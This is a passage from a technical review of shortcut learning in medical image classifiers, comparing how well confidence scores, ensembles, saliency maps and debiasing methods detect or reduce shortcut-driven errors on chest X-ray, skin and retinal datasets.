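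A learned scorer such as ConfidNet could in principle pick up that "no effusion" is often wrong for women whose X-rays show signs of fluid. But in the CheXpert experiment, only 5% of the training images went against the link between sex and effusion, and the network may have memorised many of them. Holding out a tenth of the images would give the scorer about 109 such cases to learn from. Ordinary validation might not reveal the weakness, because validation and test images often contain the same misleading correlation as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

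### Ensembles trained on coloured digits

Disagreement within an ensemble sometimes rises sharply when a shortcut fails. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In one version, they coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its group, and in another, only a single pixel in the corner. They added the colour cue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images.

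They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen. When colour had been a strong shortcut, the networks often chose different groups with almost complete confidence. If each of three networks gives a different group a probability of 1, the average is 1/3 for every group, which is the highest possible uncertainty. The MSP of the averaged prediction would flag such an image just as well as a measure of disagreement would.

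The single coloured pixel caused weaker disagreement among the networks. When it was present in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training, so the level of disagreement a developer saw could depend on when training stopped.

These results are a limited test of failure detection. Every prediction on a zero is wrong, so there are no correct predictions to rank against the errors. The plots also show only the least confident 20% of predictions. On uncoloured images of familiar digits, the disagreement was generally less pronounced, although the networks had clearly learned to depend on colour. Their accuracy on these images fell from 97% with no shortcut in training to 41% when every training image was coloured.

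Missing colour and a missing drain also differ in how often they appear in the training images. If every training image is coloured, training does not determine what the networks should predict for an uncoloured one, so separately trained networks can disagree. Films without drains, however, are common in chest X-ray collections, and most of them show no pneumothorax. Every network can therefore learn the same shortcut, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a shared shortcut causes no disagreement.

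The digit result is more relevant when a cue disappears or changes in a way that the training data did not include. For example, if every training film had a text marker and the networks in an ensemble relied on it, their predictions might disagree much more than usual on films from a hospital that uses no markers. However, Wimmer and colleagues did not test medical images.

### The closest medical test

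No medical benchmark appears to have compared confidence scores separately on cases where a learned shortcut misleads the classifier. Jones and colleagues came closest, but they tested only the MSP and the spread from MC dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores without separating errors by cause.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) built a pneumothorax classifier with support devices as a shortcut, but it aimed to find and describe groups of failures rather than give each new image a confidence score.

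The nearest comparison of several scores uses unfamiliar objects. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. They then tested the networks on images with these objects. The table shows the AUROCs for one network design:

| Score | Detecting rulers | Detecting errors, skin | Detecting annotations | Detecting errors, breast |
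|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.524 | 0.624 |
| MC dropout, averaged softmax | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.519 | 0.622 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged softmax | 0.527 | 0.619 | 0.533 | 0.623 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.725 | 0.578 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was much better than the three softmax scores at detecting the rulers and annotations but worse at detecting errors. The softmax scores performed almost equally, and none of them detected errors well.

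Anthony and Kamnitsas also removed the object from each of the 478 affected images by covering it with pixels from the same image. Comparing the two versions showed how the object affected the diagnosis. In some cases the object made the network more confident, possibly because it resembled a pattern the network had learned to associate with a disease.

Some predictions on images with a ruler or annotation were correct only when that object was present. Applying an MSP threshold increased the share of these predictions among the accepted images with rulers or annotations. Failure AUROC counts them as successes, although the same object could cause an error in another patient's image. A high failure AUROC can therefore partly reflect correct predictions that depend on a shortcut.

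Anthony and Kamnitsas got better results by using both scores in turn, first rejecting images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with a low MSP. The remaining predictions were more accurate and less affected by the objects, but the system rejected more images. This helps with objects that are absent from the training data, but it may do little about a drain that appears there thousands of times.

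### Heat maps as a second signal

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, the map might reveal this even when the MSP is high. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested whether such maps help detect errors.

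A convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) were trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They were then tested on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified up to 12 findings per X-ray as present or absent, making 303,768 decisions in total.

The researchers reduced each map to a number, called enrichment, by dividing the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, enrichment is 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1. They then used logistic regression, fitted on half of the NIH test patients, to combine two confidence measures, once with enrichment and once without. The two measures were the margin (the distance from the decision threshold on the logit scale) and how closely the predictions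 for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed.

The main analysis covered positive predictions, of which 47% to 66% were wrong, depending on the network and the source. The table shows the failure AUROC of enrichment alone and the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to the two confidence measures, with 95% intervals.

| Network | X-rays | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
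| Convolutional | NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| | Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| | Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.524 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| | Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| | Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

For negative predictions, where an error means a missed finding, the largest gain was 0.008. The intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any source when the combination was fitted at NIH.

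The margin detected failures only modestly well. For the convolutional network's positive predictions, the margin's failure AUROC was 0.646 at NIH, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 in Hanoi. But it was more useful than the maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of these predictions were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered the error rate to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment.

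Enrichment made the convolutional network's results worse in Hanoi because its relation to correctness reversed there. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated maps were more often right. The relation changed in a similar way when the maps were produced by two other methods.

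Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital and how often each was wrong. Within individual findings, enrichment's typical failure AUROC was close to chance at both NIH (0.51) and Hanoi (0.53). The NIH labels came from automated analysis of radiology reports, so some predictions counted as wrong there may have been real findings that the labels missed.

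Refitting the regression with labelled cases from each hospital improved the detection of missed findings but not of wrong positive predictions. For missed findings, failure AUROC rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A hospital would need its own labels to get these gains, and the researchers suggest using those labels to adjust thresholds and confidence scores instead.

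The convolutional network's maps were unlikely to help much, because each full map sums to the logit for its finding, apart from a constant factor and offset. The map therefore shows where the evidence lies but is not independent evidence. The location could still have been informative, but the evidence for false positives usually came from inside the chest too.

The study did not label shortcuts, so it can't show whether maps would help with shortcut errors. Enrichment would be a poor way to find a network that relies on chest drains, because much of the drain lies inside the chest. It is more likely to work for cues outside the body, such as text markers. Even a map that highlights drains exactly wouldn't help with an untreated patient, whose film has no drain.

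### Removing the shortcut in training

If no score reliably catches shortcut errors, the alternative is to train a network that makes fewer of them. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They repeated the CheXpert task with a smaller network and added a second task, detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images.

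The simplest method, rebalancing, repeats images from the rare combinations until all four combinations are equally common. With these proportions, each image of a woman with an effusion appears in training about 19 times as often as each image of a man with one.

Feature disentanglement splits the network's features into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the shortcut, and penalises any dependence between them:

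$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

The methods measure the dependence *D* in different ways. One uses distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent. Another, MINE, trains an extra network to estimate their mutual information. Adversarial training instead penalises the main network when a second classifier can predict the shortcut from the main network's features.

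The table shows the AUROC for detecting the disease on the original test images and on images with the link inverted.

| Training method | Effusion, original | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, original | Drusen, inverted | Training time, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 19 min |
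| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 52 min |

For effusion, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On the retinal scans, combining it with distance correlation raised the inverted AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. The combination also removed more of the shortcut from the features. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the disease features 85% of the time after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combined method, compared with 50% by guessing.

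The benefit depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the retinal scans, clear improvements appeared only when the filter matched the label in about 90% or more of the images. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

Müller and Berens did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether the remaining errors are easier to flag. Jones and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. After they trained networks to do well on the worst-performing group, a single MSP threshold treated groups more equally.

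All the methods in the table need a label for the shortcut on every training image. They also train the network's features, so they can't be used when a hospital adds only a final layer to a fixed, pretrained network. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) addresses that case by calibrating predictions separately for groups with and without the shortcut, as if the disease were equally common in both. In the pneumothorax example, this would remove the shift of 2.94 and leave only the visible signs. The paper reports large improvements over other methods on chest drains, but using the method still requires knowing which films show a drain.

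Removing one shortcut can leave others in place. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 X-ray collection in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Networks trained on it relied on side markers, annotations and image borders, and a network that can no longer use one of these may switch to another.
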